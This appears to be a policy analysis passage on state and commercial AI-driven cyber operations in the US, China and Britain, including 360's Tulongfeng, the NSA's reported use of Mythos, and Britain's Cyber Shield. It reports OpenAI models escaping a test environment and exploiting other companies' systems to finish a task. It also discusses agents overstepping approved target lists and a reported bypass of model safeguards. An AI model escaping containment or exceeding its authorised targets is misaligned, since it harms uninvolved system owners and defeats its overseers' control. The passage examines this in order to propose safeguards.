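The NSA's work with AI companies goes beyond testing. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the agency was working with them against foreign espionage. Earlier press reports had claimed that the NSA also asked the companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, but the agency did not say whether it had.

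### Cyber Command's interchangeable models

US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, got its first dedicated funding for AI in 2026. Its budget request put the new project at roughly $5 million, a tiny sum by Pentagon standards. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is spending the money on trials of commercial AI tools and on the infrastructure to run them.

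That infrastructure lets operators switch models without rebuilding their tools. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's first chief AI officer, said it should work even with "an open-source made-in-China model" if operators want one. The design protects the command if it loses access to a supplier's model, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export dispute between the company and the administration. An open-weight model on the command's own machines would avoid that problem, and no outside company would see what the operators asked it to do.

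However, models can behave differently even with the same tools and instructions. In Barnes's simulated intrusions, one model hit innocent targets in almost twice as many episodes as another under those conditions. Cyber Command would need to test each new model on the work it is meant to do. The ease of switching models would become a danger if it skipped these tests to save time.

Novotny said the command was trying out different levels of human oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". This is a public commitment by the official responsible, though a conference remark is easier to drop than a written rule. The commitment also leaves a lot of room for autonomy. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people approved each major stage while the model did most of the tactical work. "In the loop" could describe a commander who approves an operation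 once or a specialist who approves every command, and Novotny did not specify which.

Asked about the danger to civilians, Novotny said that existing military rules cover it. "If we train a model to go hack an entire country", Novotny said, the command would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools there, and would check that the model followed its instructions. But knowing about a hospital only helps if the model can recognise the hospital's systems from inside a network. Its records may be on a rented server shared with other businesses, at an address that doesn't identify the hospital.

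### IKE

Cyber Command's best-known planning system, IKE, is older than today's language models. It began in 2013 as Plan X, a DARPA project to let commanders plan operations on a map of computer networks, much as they plan ground operations on a map of terrain. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office developed it further under the name IKE, and it moved to Cyber Command in 2021.

IKE combines information about networks and the readiness of the command's own teams. Its developers added machine learning to help commanders compare possible operations and estimate their effects. It does a different job from a system like Atlantis or Mythos. A model may find a way into a server, but a commander still has to know which network the server belongs to, whether another American team is already inside it, and what else would stop working if the server went down.

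The public record does not show whether IKE now uses frontier models. If it does, planning and attacking may become harder to distinguish, because the same agent could propose an operation and carry it out, leaving the commander little to do in between except approve it.

### Twenty

The government also pays outside companies for offensive tools. One of them, Twenty, opened in 2024 and uses AI to help military hackers automate and speed up their break-ins. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025).

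In 2026 Twenty raised another $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its early backers include In-Q-Tel, which invests for the US intelligence agencies. Washington Technology's *Twenty closes $100M Series B round for offensive cyber tech development* describes the company's products as tools that give operators AI and automation but still require human judgement.

Twenty's valuation is about 80 times the maximum value of the 2025 contracts, and the government may pay less than that maximum. Investors evidently expect a much larger market. Neither the valuation nor the contract value is evidence that the tools work. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the British AI Security Institute's test networks, but no comparable public test exists for Twenty's products.

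### Reports that the NSA uses Mythos to attack

The evidence on the NSA's use of Mythos comes from three newsrooms citing anonymous sources, and their accounts differ. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Axios could not establish how the agency was using it, and noted that most other organisations with the model were scanning their own systems for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

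In June the Financial Times reported, also citing unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises the story. Its headline describes the operations as already under way against China and Iran, but its text says only that Mythos "could be used" to break into networks there, and that the engineers' role in active operations was unclear. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has publicly confirmed the Financial Times account.

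A later New York Times report, which Defense One summarises, described the NSA's use of Mythos as experimental. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the agency was using the model to test the defences of American military networks, and was evaluating how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

Finding a weakness in a foreign network is a step towards breaking into it, so all three accounts could be true if the sources are describing different parts of the work. Together they make it likely that the NSA has Mythos and has at least explored using it against foreign targets, but they don't establish that the agency has used it to break into anything.

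Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon began cutting ties with the company and pressing its suppliers to do the same, and it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA obtained an exemption.

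Anthropic can reconcile the two positions more easily than the Pentagon can. Neither of Anthropic's stated objections covers spying on foreign governments' networks, so it could help the NSA without dropping them. The Pentagon, however, was telling a court that Anthropic's products endangered national security while one of its own agencies used the most powerful of those products.

Cyber defence fared worse at first. In April, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not.

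The military has also turned to AI suppliers other than Anthropic. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their technology available on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. Under a national security directive issued in June, defence and intelligence agencies must give their staff the most advanced models without delay and avoid depending on one supplier.

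### Private companies against foreign criminals

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. According to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*, it carries out the administration's promise to "unleash the private sector", made in its March cyber strategy. An expert quoted by CyberScoop called it a "pretty big shift in U.S. cyber policy".

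Each company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and may act only against approved targets, according to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) places the programme in the National Coordination Center of the Homeland Security Task Force, under one director from each department. Companies may carry out "cyber surveillance operations", which gather information, and "cyber effects operations", which in American usage include disrupting or damaging systems.

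The possible targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrimes against the United States, its people or its interests. Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) gives ransomware, fraud, sextortion and economic espionage as examples. The definition excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one.

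Many criminal groups have some connection to a state. For example, a ransomware gang might work for profit but sometimes pass stolen files to its country's intelligence service. A company could receive permission to attack such a gang because the gang is neither part of the government nor wholly under its direction. Just Security adds that officials are to assume a group is a permissible target unless US intelligence agencies can produce clear intelligence linking it to a foreign government. This presumption makes the programme faster, because proof of state links can take months or never arrive, but it also makes it more likely that an American contractor will break into a foreign intelligence operation by mistake.

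The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. These limits would rule out an attack on a power station that a hospital depends on. They would probably allow a contractor to wipe a gang's servers, even if innocent customers of the same hosting company lost data. According to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), the public text has a classified annex, which may contain further rules. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* finds that the public part "lacks key details that will make or break the effort".

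The public text has no rule on AI agents, so it does not exclude them. Just Security thinks the administration is probably open to contractors using them, perhaps in long-running operations, but treats the question as undecided. Contractors would have a commercial incentive to use them, since an agent can work through many targets for the cost of a few hours of specialist time.

An approved list of targets is a weaker safeguard for an agent than for a person. Criminals often work from machines they have hijacked, so reaching a gang's server may mean going through a computer at a dentist's office or a university. A human operator would probably stop to ask whether the permission covers those machines, but an agent might carry on. Just Security cites a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI models, including an unreleased prototype, broke out of a test environment and exploited zero-days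 in other companies' systems to complete an evaluation task. OpenAI had tried to contain its models, whereas an agent in a contractor's operation would have permission to attack from the start, and only its understanding of the target list would keep it from attacking other people's systems.

Just Security proposes conditions for using agents in the programme, including realistic tests beforehand, live monitoring, a working way to shut the agent down, logs that nobody can alter, and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its approved limits. It would also give agents a shorter list of permitted targets than human operators have. When the proposal appeared in August, officials were still writing the programme's detailed rules.

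## What are China's state and its security companies building?

American companies can choose whether to report software flaws to Gold Eagle, whereas a company in China that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the government within two days, often before a patch exists. Chinese security companies also run AI systems that search for flaws. The best documented belongs to 360, a Beijing company that says its system has found more than 15,000 flaws. The reporting rules are public, but outsiders have confirmed very little of what 360 claims, and they mostly have to infer what the intelligence services do with reported flaws.

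### What the 2021 rules require

The rules took effect on 1 September 2021. Western accounts often say they bind everyone who finds a flaw. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a US congressional commission, says companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover.

China's rules require only companies that provide hardware or software to report flaws, according to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a law firm's summary. These companies have two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Garrigues, another law firm, reads the rules the same way in *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* (2021). The rules encourage other people to report flaws to the state but do not require them to. A provider that refuses to comply risks a fine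 of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

Other restrictions still leave researchers few alternatives. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they go through the industry and police ministries. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds the missing check in the image library from the earlier example. The researcher may write to the volunteer who maintains the library, even if the volunteer lives abroad, and need not tell any official. But if a Chinese phone maker uses the library and learns of the flaw, it must warn the volunteer and report to the ministry within two days. According to SESEC, the report must identify the product and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm. The ministry could therefore have a useful description of the flaw while the volunteer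 is still writing the patch.

Companies may also feel pressure to report more than the rules demand. In late 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after the company found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source library that Alibaba did not make, and did not promptly tell the ministry. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) cites the case as a sign that researchers must also report flaws in other people's software, though it says only that this "seems" to be so. The case is better evidence of what the ministry expects from its partners than of what the law requires.

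### Where the reports go

The rules require the industry ministry to share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyber incidents. The industry ministry does not publish them.

CNCERT/CC runs its own database and gives certain organisations access to it. Cary and Del Rosso found that the list of organisations with access includes the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. The list also includes a military contractor with links to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. This establishes a route from the industry ministry to the MSS, but the list doesn't show which reports the MSS reads.

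The MSS also gets flaws more directly, through a separate database it runs called CNNVD, which had 151 security companies as partners in 2023. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the requirements for all three tiers that the partners supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, assuming every company meets its quota. The quotas apply only to companies that choose to become partners.

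### Evidence that hackers use the reported flaws

The best evidence predates the 2021 rules. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that CNNVD tended to publish serious flaws late, and concluded that the MSS had probably passed them to its hackers before publishing them. The MSS then removed the historical data from CNNVD's website.

The evidence on the 2021 rules is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the rules a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso note that CNCERT/CC's database for industrial control systems published ten flaws in 2022, down from a few hundred a year in 2018–2020. They suspect the industry ministry was not telling the makers about flaws that others had reported. One foreign company told them it submitted flaws in its own products and received nothing back.

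However, they also think the agencies had bureaucratic problems applying the rules, and CNCERT/CC was holding back publications until patches came out. Slow patching or poor coordination could have caused much of the fall without any plan to hoard flaws.

A report's usefulness to an attacker also depends on timing. Cary and Del Rosso cite an estimate that makers took nine days on average to patch a reported flaw in 2018–2019. If a company reports on the second day, the state has about a week before the patch, plus however long the victims take to install it. A week is a short time to build a reliable exploit by hand, but if AI cuts that work to hours or days, early reports become much more valuable to an intelligence service without any change in the rules.

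The system also has defensive uses. Security companies with access to the reports could write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists, and the industry ministry has a team that helps mobile app makers fix flaws. This help could matter because many Chinese technology companies have weak security.

### Hacking contests

Hacking contests are another source of flaws. In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign contests. The researchers had won large prizes there for breaking into common products, whose makers then learned of the flaws. The chief executive of the security company 360 said that year that flaws were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China.

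China set up the Tianfu Cup as an alternative. Leaked files from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon contain a chat about asking the police ministry for zero-days from the contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the files for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Bloomberg that they pointed to a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry (Insurance Journal, 2025). The chat shows that i-Soon wanted the flaws and thought the ministry had them, but not that i-Soon received any.

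The Tianfu Cup returned on 29–30 January 2026 after two years without a contest. The police ministry now organises it, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. The targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and Chrome, and the organisers published no results. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* puts the prize pool at about $140,000, against $1.9 million paid out in 2021. VPNCentral is a minor site, so its figure needs caution, but if it is right, money is no longer the main reason for a top team to enter.

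Most Chinese hacking contests are for training and recruitment. The Atlantic Council counted 129 different contests held since 2004 with support from the police ministry, the MSS and the military. More than 35,000 people took part in the largest, the Wangding Cup, in a single year.

### 360 and its two systems

360 won the 2026 Tianfu Cup and says that AI helped find about half of the flaws it discovered there. The company began with consumer antivirus software and later took on work for businesses and government. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, sits on China's top political advisory body, according to Quartz. 360 is the clearest public example in China of a national champion, a private company that a state favours and relies on for a strategic capability. However, the accounts of its AI systems mention no government contract to build them.

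Zhou presented two systems in Beijing on 24 June 2026. One of them, Tulongfeng, searches for software flaws. Its agents first decide which parts of a program an attacker is most likely to reach, then follow data from file to file to see where it could cause harm. According to 电脑商情在线's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the system then builds an isolated copy of the target, writes an exploit and runs it, so that each finding is "confirmed" before being listed. Afterwards the agents review their own performance.

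In the image library, one agent would find the code that opens untrusted files, another would trace the false number to the place where the program overwrites its memory, and a third would build a file to prove that the flaw exists. These steps resemble those of the AI Cyber Challenge systems, but Tulongfeng is supposed to go further and write a working exploit. The trade report doesn't describe an agent that writes patches.

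Yitianzhen automates defence and incident response by planning tasks for a particular network, judging alerts and coordinating the response. *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*, from the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), reports that Zhou released both systems that day. But 王's *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*, a report for a financial news site, describes Yitianzhen as still planned. The launch coverage gives neither Yitianzhen's false-alarm rate nor the actions it may take without human approval.

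Those limits are worth asking about because, in the same report, Zhou calls it highly dangerous to let an agent with open-ended reasoning run freely inside a company's network, since nobody can predict which tools it will use or how.

360 is offering both systems first to Chinese suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure, under a plan called Panshi Shield. About 20 suppliers have joined, including the makers of the Kylin operating system and Phytium processors. Zhou modelled the plan on Project Glasswing, which had no Chinese members, and argued that China should find the flaws in its own products before anyone else does.

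### Why 360 uses many agents

Zhou said that Chinese models were still 20–30% behind the best Western ones in basic ability and that China could not wait for them to catch up. 360 therefore combines models with its own records of flaws, its experts' methods and automated tools. Zhou likened the American approach to training a "genius hacker" and 360's to organising a professional team.

The idea is sound in principle, because a system that can check its own findings can afford to fail often. Suppose that the best model finds a certain flaw in 40% of attempts and a weaker one finds it in 30%. If the attempts are independent, the chances of finding it are:

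- stronger model, five attempts: 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%
- weaker model, five attempts: 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%
- weaker model, seven attempts: 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 92%

Two more attempts close the gap. These percentages are invented. Extra attempts do not help when the weaker model cannot do a necessary step at all, such as the cryptographic calculations in the AI Cyber Challenge's cURL tasks.

Zhou didn't explain how the 20–30% figure was measured, so it is best read as an admission of a gap. The contrast with the United States is also overstated, because American systems such as RoboDuck divide the work among agents too.

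### How well do 360's claims hold up?

The number of flaws that 360 claims has risen quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws claimed | What 360 said about them |
|---|---|---|
| April | about 1,000 | more than 50 of high severity |
| 24 June | 3,432 | 105 confirmed by Chinese authorities |
| 4 November | more than 15,000 | no total for confirmed flaws |

The first figure comes from company announcements that Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, analysed for the research group Natto Thoughts. Benincasa thought 360's AI was significant but did not match the reasoning described for Mythos. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that he found it closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work. He made that assessment before the June launch. He also told Bloomberg that the underlying ability was maturing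 even if 360 had overstated some of its claims, according to Insurance Journal.

The 105 confirmed flaws were about 3% of the June total. The other 97% may also be real, since 360 may not have submitted them or the authorities may not have finished checking. 电脑商情在线 reports that the authorities rated all 105 as high-risk, while 雷峰网 says only that the national database gave several flaws that rating. Neither names the authority that confirmed the 105 or explains what it checked. The confirmation shows that at least 105 of the findings reached the Chinese state, but it is unknown whether the software's makers heard about them before the state did.

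360 claimed to have found a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. 360 may have found it independently and reported it later or not at all, or its claim may be wrong. 360 also says that its agent took minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. The dispute over the Windows flaw does not extend to this one, but it is a reason to seek Microsoft's confirmation of both claims. In June, Zhou said that Microsoft had recognised 360's Windows, Office and Excel discoveries.

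Findings in open-source projects are easier to check. 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), which is company publicity, describes 13 zero-days in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and says the project had confirmed 12 and fixed five. If that is accurate, 360 discloses at least some flaws to foreign developers.

The November figures appear in 环球网's *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (2026), an article on the website of the state-run Global Times. For the total to rise from 3,432 to 15,000 in 133 days, Tulongfeng would have needed to find about 87 flaws a day. A large group of agents could produce that many reports, but people would need a lot of time to check them all. Anthropic's open-source scan left its assessors with a large backlog in May.

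The same article reports that Tulongfeng scored 99.4% on CyberGym, an international benchmark. The score is impressive, but it is for reproducing known vulnerabilities, which is easier than finding new ones. Tulongfeng also passed an assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. This is not an outside check, because the academy is a state institute and one of four bodies that oversee the industry ministry's flaw database.

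Reuters could not verify the June claims, and The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* found no independent tests of the kind that exist for American models. Without a list of the flaws, outsiders cannot tell how many are duplicates, trivial or still unpatched. The claims about Mythos have stronger support, because Mozilla repaired the flaws that Mythos found in Firefox.

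### State research, the armed forces and open models

China's government was backing automated hacking long before Tulongfeng. In 2017, a year after DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, it began a series of contests for machines that find, exploit and patch flaws. Cary argues in *Robot Hacking Games* (2021) that such tools could help a country find flaws before its adversaries do. 360's chief executive called the technology an "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that can offset a stronger opponent's advantage.

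The industry ministry also pays for research. A project on internet-connected vehicles funded at least 61 contracts. Cary and Del Rosso think six of them probably went to a laboratory at the security company Qi An Xin, whose researchers have published attacks on foreign cars, including Teslas. The project was meant to improve safety, but the flaws it found also went into the ministry's database. In 2019 a state institute hired a company to automate the checking and scoring of reported flaws, similar to the work Gold Eagle took on seven years later.

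Much less is public about the armed forces. USCC reported in 2022 that the military's Strategic Support Force could call on civilian data centres and on militias recruited from telephone companies, security firms and universities. China dissolved that force in 2024 and moved its cyber units into a new Cyberspace Force, and some of the old arrangements may have survived. There is little public evidence of which AI systems the new force uses.

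Other companies are working on similar tools. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a group of agents that search for flaws and practise attack and defence. The figure of 33 again comes from the company itself.

A state agency may not need any of these products. In June, Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, predicted that a Chinese model of Mythos's class would appear before the first quarter of 2027. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level sooner by one measure, roughly matching Claude Mythos 5 in the British tests. The MSS or the military could run that model themselves, though so could any other government. If 360 still has an advantage, it probably comes from its records of past flaws and its specialists' experience.

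### Beijing's denials and accusations

The Chinese government denies hacking other countries and says it opposes all cyberattacks. It regularly accuses the United States of hacking. In 2022 China's national computer virus centre and 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. Qi An Xin, the company with the vehicle laboratory, has also accused the NSA of hacking.

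360 is a poor independent source on these cases, because it investigates alongside the state and sells protection against the attacks it describes. But Chinese fears of American hacking have some basis. Zhou, who likened Mythos to a nuclear weapon, warned that Americans could use it to search Chinese systems for flaws while China had no equivalent. The NSA was reportedly already evaluating Mythos for that purpose.

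## How do Britain and other states build programmes on foreign AI models?

Few governments can train a frontier model, so most have to use somebody else's. In 2026 Britain used commercial models to search its own code for flaws, quickly and cheaply. It now plans a national defence system, Cyber Shield, that would need such models day and night. But in June an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, and most users waited more than two weeks to get them back.

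### Britain's trial on its own code

Teams from nine British government organisations met every week for a month to scan the government's public code with frontier models, alongside specialists from AISI and the NCSC. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department, let the teams build their own tools. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published on 12 June 2026, puts the cost of using the models at £13,000.

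One team passed each project's code through six AI agents in turn, and each agent challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered its rating of a suspected flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line of the results by hand.

Another team ran ordinary scanning tools and gave a model their output as leads. The model read the code behind each lead, looked for ways to combine small weaknesses into a full attack, and checked which ones were valid. A third group turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of instructions for Claude so that anyone could repeat it.

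One of the flaws was in the automated process that handles code changes for an important digital service. An outsider could run code of their choosing on the machine behind that process by posting a specially written comment on a proposed change. They might then have stolen access keys and tampered with the project.

The teams reported 407 findings, at about £32 of model use each. Each real, new flaw cost more than that, because departments already knew about some of the findings and had other safeguards against them. The case study gives no count of confirmed flaws. The £13,000 spent on the models excludes staff time. If a specialist on £50 an hour spent an hour checking each finding (both figures are invented), the checking would cost about £20,000, more than the models did. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

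Ministers have since quoted bigger numbers. The summary of an October press release from the Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), says two pilots "identified and addressed over 1,000 vulnerabilities", but the main text calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. Later that month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in some public bodies, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. The 500 sounds most like a count of real, new flaws, but outsiders can't easily check a figure from a broadcast interview.

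The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reports that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. It says that, with well-designed tools, many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well, but it gives no scores, so the size of the remaining difference is unclear. For a country with no frontier model of its own, this is the most useful result because, if the finding is right, a team that lost access to its preferred model could switch to another.

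The teams could also send public code to a model provider with little further review, because departments check code before they publish it. The next phase will include private code, so a department will have to decide whether a foreign company's computers may process, say, the full workings of its tax system.

### Cyber Shield

In April 2026 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, called on AI companies to help build national cyber defences, and the UK Government (2026) announced another £90 million over three years for cyber resilience. In May GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency had a blueprint for a national cyber defence built on AI agents. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ wants this defence to be operational within five years.

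The NCSC published an outline of Cyber Shield on 7 July. It expects attackers to be able to carry out whole intrusions without human help soon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, and wants defenders to be able to react as fast. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists the six functions that the NCSC thinks the system needs:

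- AI that is reliable and explainable enough for owners to let it change live systems
- agents that can work for one organisation or for the whole country, and that cooperate securely
- automatic discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities
- sharing between organisations, so that an agent can use what another has learned about a threat
- automatic scanning of important British internet addresses, to measure the country's exposure
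- automatic countermeasures on a national scale, such as blocking known malicious domains

"Red" agents would attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend them. Suppose a hospital views scans with a program that contains the flawed image library from the earlier example. The red agent crashes the program by sending it a picture with a false size. The blue agent blocks pictures in that format until a patch arrives, and warns the agents at other hospitals. Meanwhile, a national scan looks for other public bodies that expose the same program to the internet. If criminals are already sending such pictures from a known domain, blocking that domain nationally could protect even organisations that have no agents.

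Little of Cyber Shield existed in July. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reported that some scanning of British networks was already running, but fully autonomous repair was not. The NCSC said some functions need "significant progress in research" and gave no timeline. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of its annual review, still describes a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response".

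It is also unclear who would command the agents. The Record reports that the organisations that own them would control them. *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*, in The Stack, reports that NCSC officials also want agents that can "run national-level operations". Computer Weekly's fuller account allows for both arrangements. A hospital would want to know which one applies before it connects anything, because automatic containment often cuts off machines that no intruder has touched. The hospital's own staff would set the limits if it were in charge, but if a national agency were, the hospital would have to agree in advance to what the agency may disconnect.

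In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allotted £60 million to Cyber Shield, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security innovators. Another £70 million will pay for a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre to search for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan points out that the announcement gives no deployment date and does not explain how far the tools will act without human oversight. The £60 million is less than the $100 million that Twenty, the American start-up that makes offensive tools, raised in a single funding round.

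Security specialists mostly welcomed the idea but doubted that the government could deliver it. A critic quoted by IT Brief UK cited the National Audit Office's finding that nearly a third of government IT is legacy technology, and that half of the vulnerable systems have no fully funded repair plan. The critic added that operators of critical infrastructure often don't know what is on their networks, and that an agent can't repair a system nobody knows about.

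Michael Jepson, who runs authorised break-ins for the security company CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that British organisations are often exposed through weak passwords, poor monitoring and bad settings, which an agent looking for technical flaws would not flag. That is a good argument against a Cyber Shield that only looks for faulty code, but agents can also look for bad settings. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute used models to look for them on its own research platform.

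The NCSC calls Cyber Shield "sovereign", but it wants to deliver the system with leading frontier AI developers, most of which are American. Britain could own the data, the tools and the agents' instructions and still lose access to the model the agents run on.

### The American export order of June 2026

On 12 June, the day the British case study came out, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. From then on, the company needed a licence to export them or give any foreign person access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Press reports said another American company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards that would let users find zero-days and write exploits.

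Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that evening. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not made the order public. But a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

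On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

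The order's legal basis was new and may have been weak. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 supported the opposite view. Congress was still considering a bill to grant the power the letter relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but for those 18 days the licence rule applied equally to all foreigners, including British hospitals.

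The US government can also delay foreign access without an export order. On 26 June another American developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. The developer called this a short-term step.

The harm from such an interruption depends on what the model is used for. If the British code trial had lost its model for 18 days, it would have finished late or switched to another model. A Cyber Shield agent guarding a hospital would stop working as soon as access ended, and attackers could learn of the outage from the news. Operators running open-weight models on their own machines would not lose access.

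### China's draft export controls

States could use open-weight models instead, but the strongest ones that AISI has tested are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

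The American order blocked remote use, which is how foreign customers get closed models. China's draft does not restrict remote use, but it could restrict private copies. A British security agency would need a private copy of a Chinese model, because using the model remotely would mean sending British code to China.

Copies that people have already downloaded will keep working, but later models might not come out. Given the gap of four to seven months that AISI estimated in July, a government that had to keep using the same copy for a year would be 16 to 19 months behind the best closed models.

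### What a government can do about the dependence

The cheapest response is to give advice and build nothing. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, warns senior leaders and network defenders that AI will help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and suggests that defenders look for ways to use AI themselves. A foreign government cannot cut off this advice, but organisations that follow it may each come to depend on a foreign supplier.

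A government that wants the best models could ask for guaranteed access, but the guarantee would have to come from Washington, perhaps as a standing licence for named allies and their staff. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order. Britain has something to offer Washington in return, since AISI tests new American models and works with the US government. But a later administration could withdraw the licence, or threaten to during a trade dispute.

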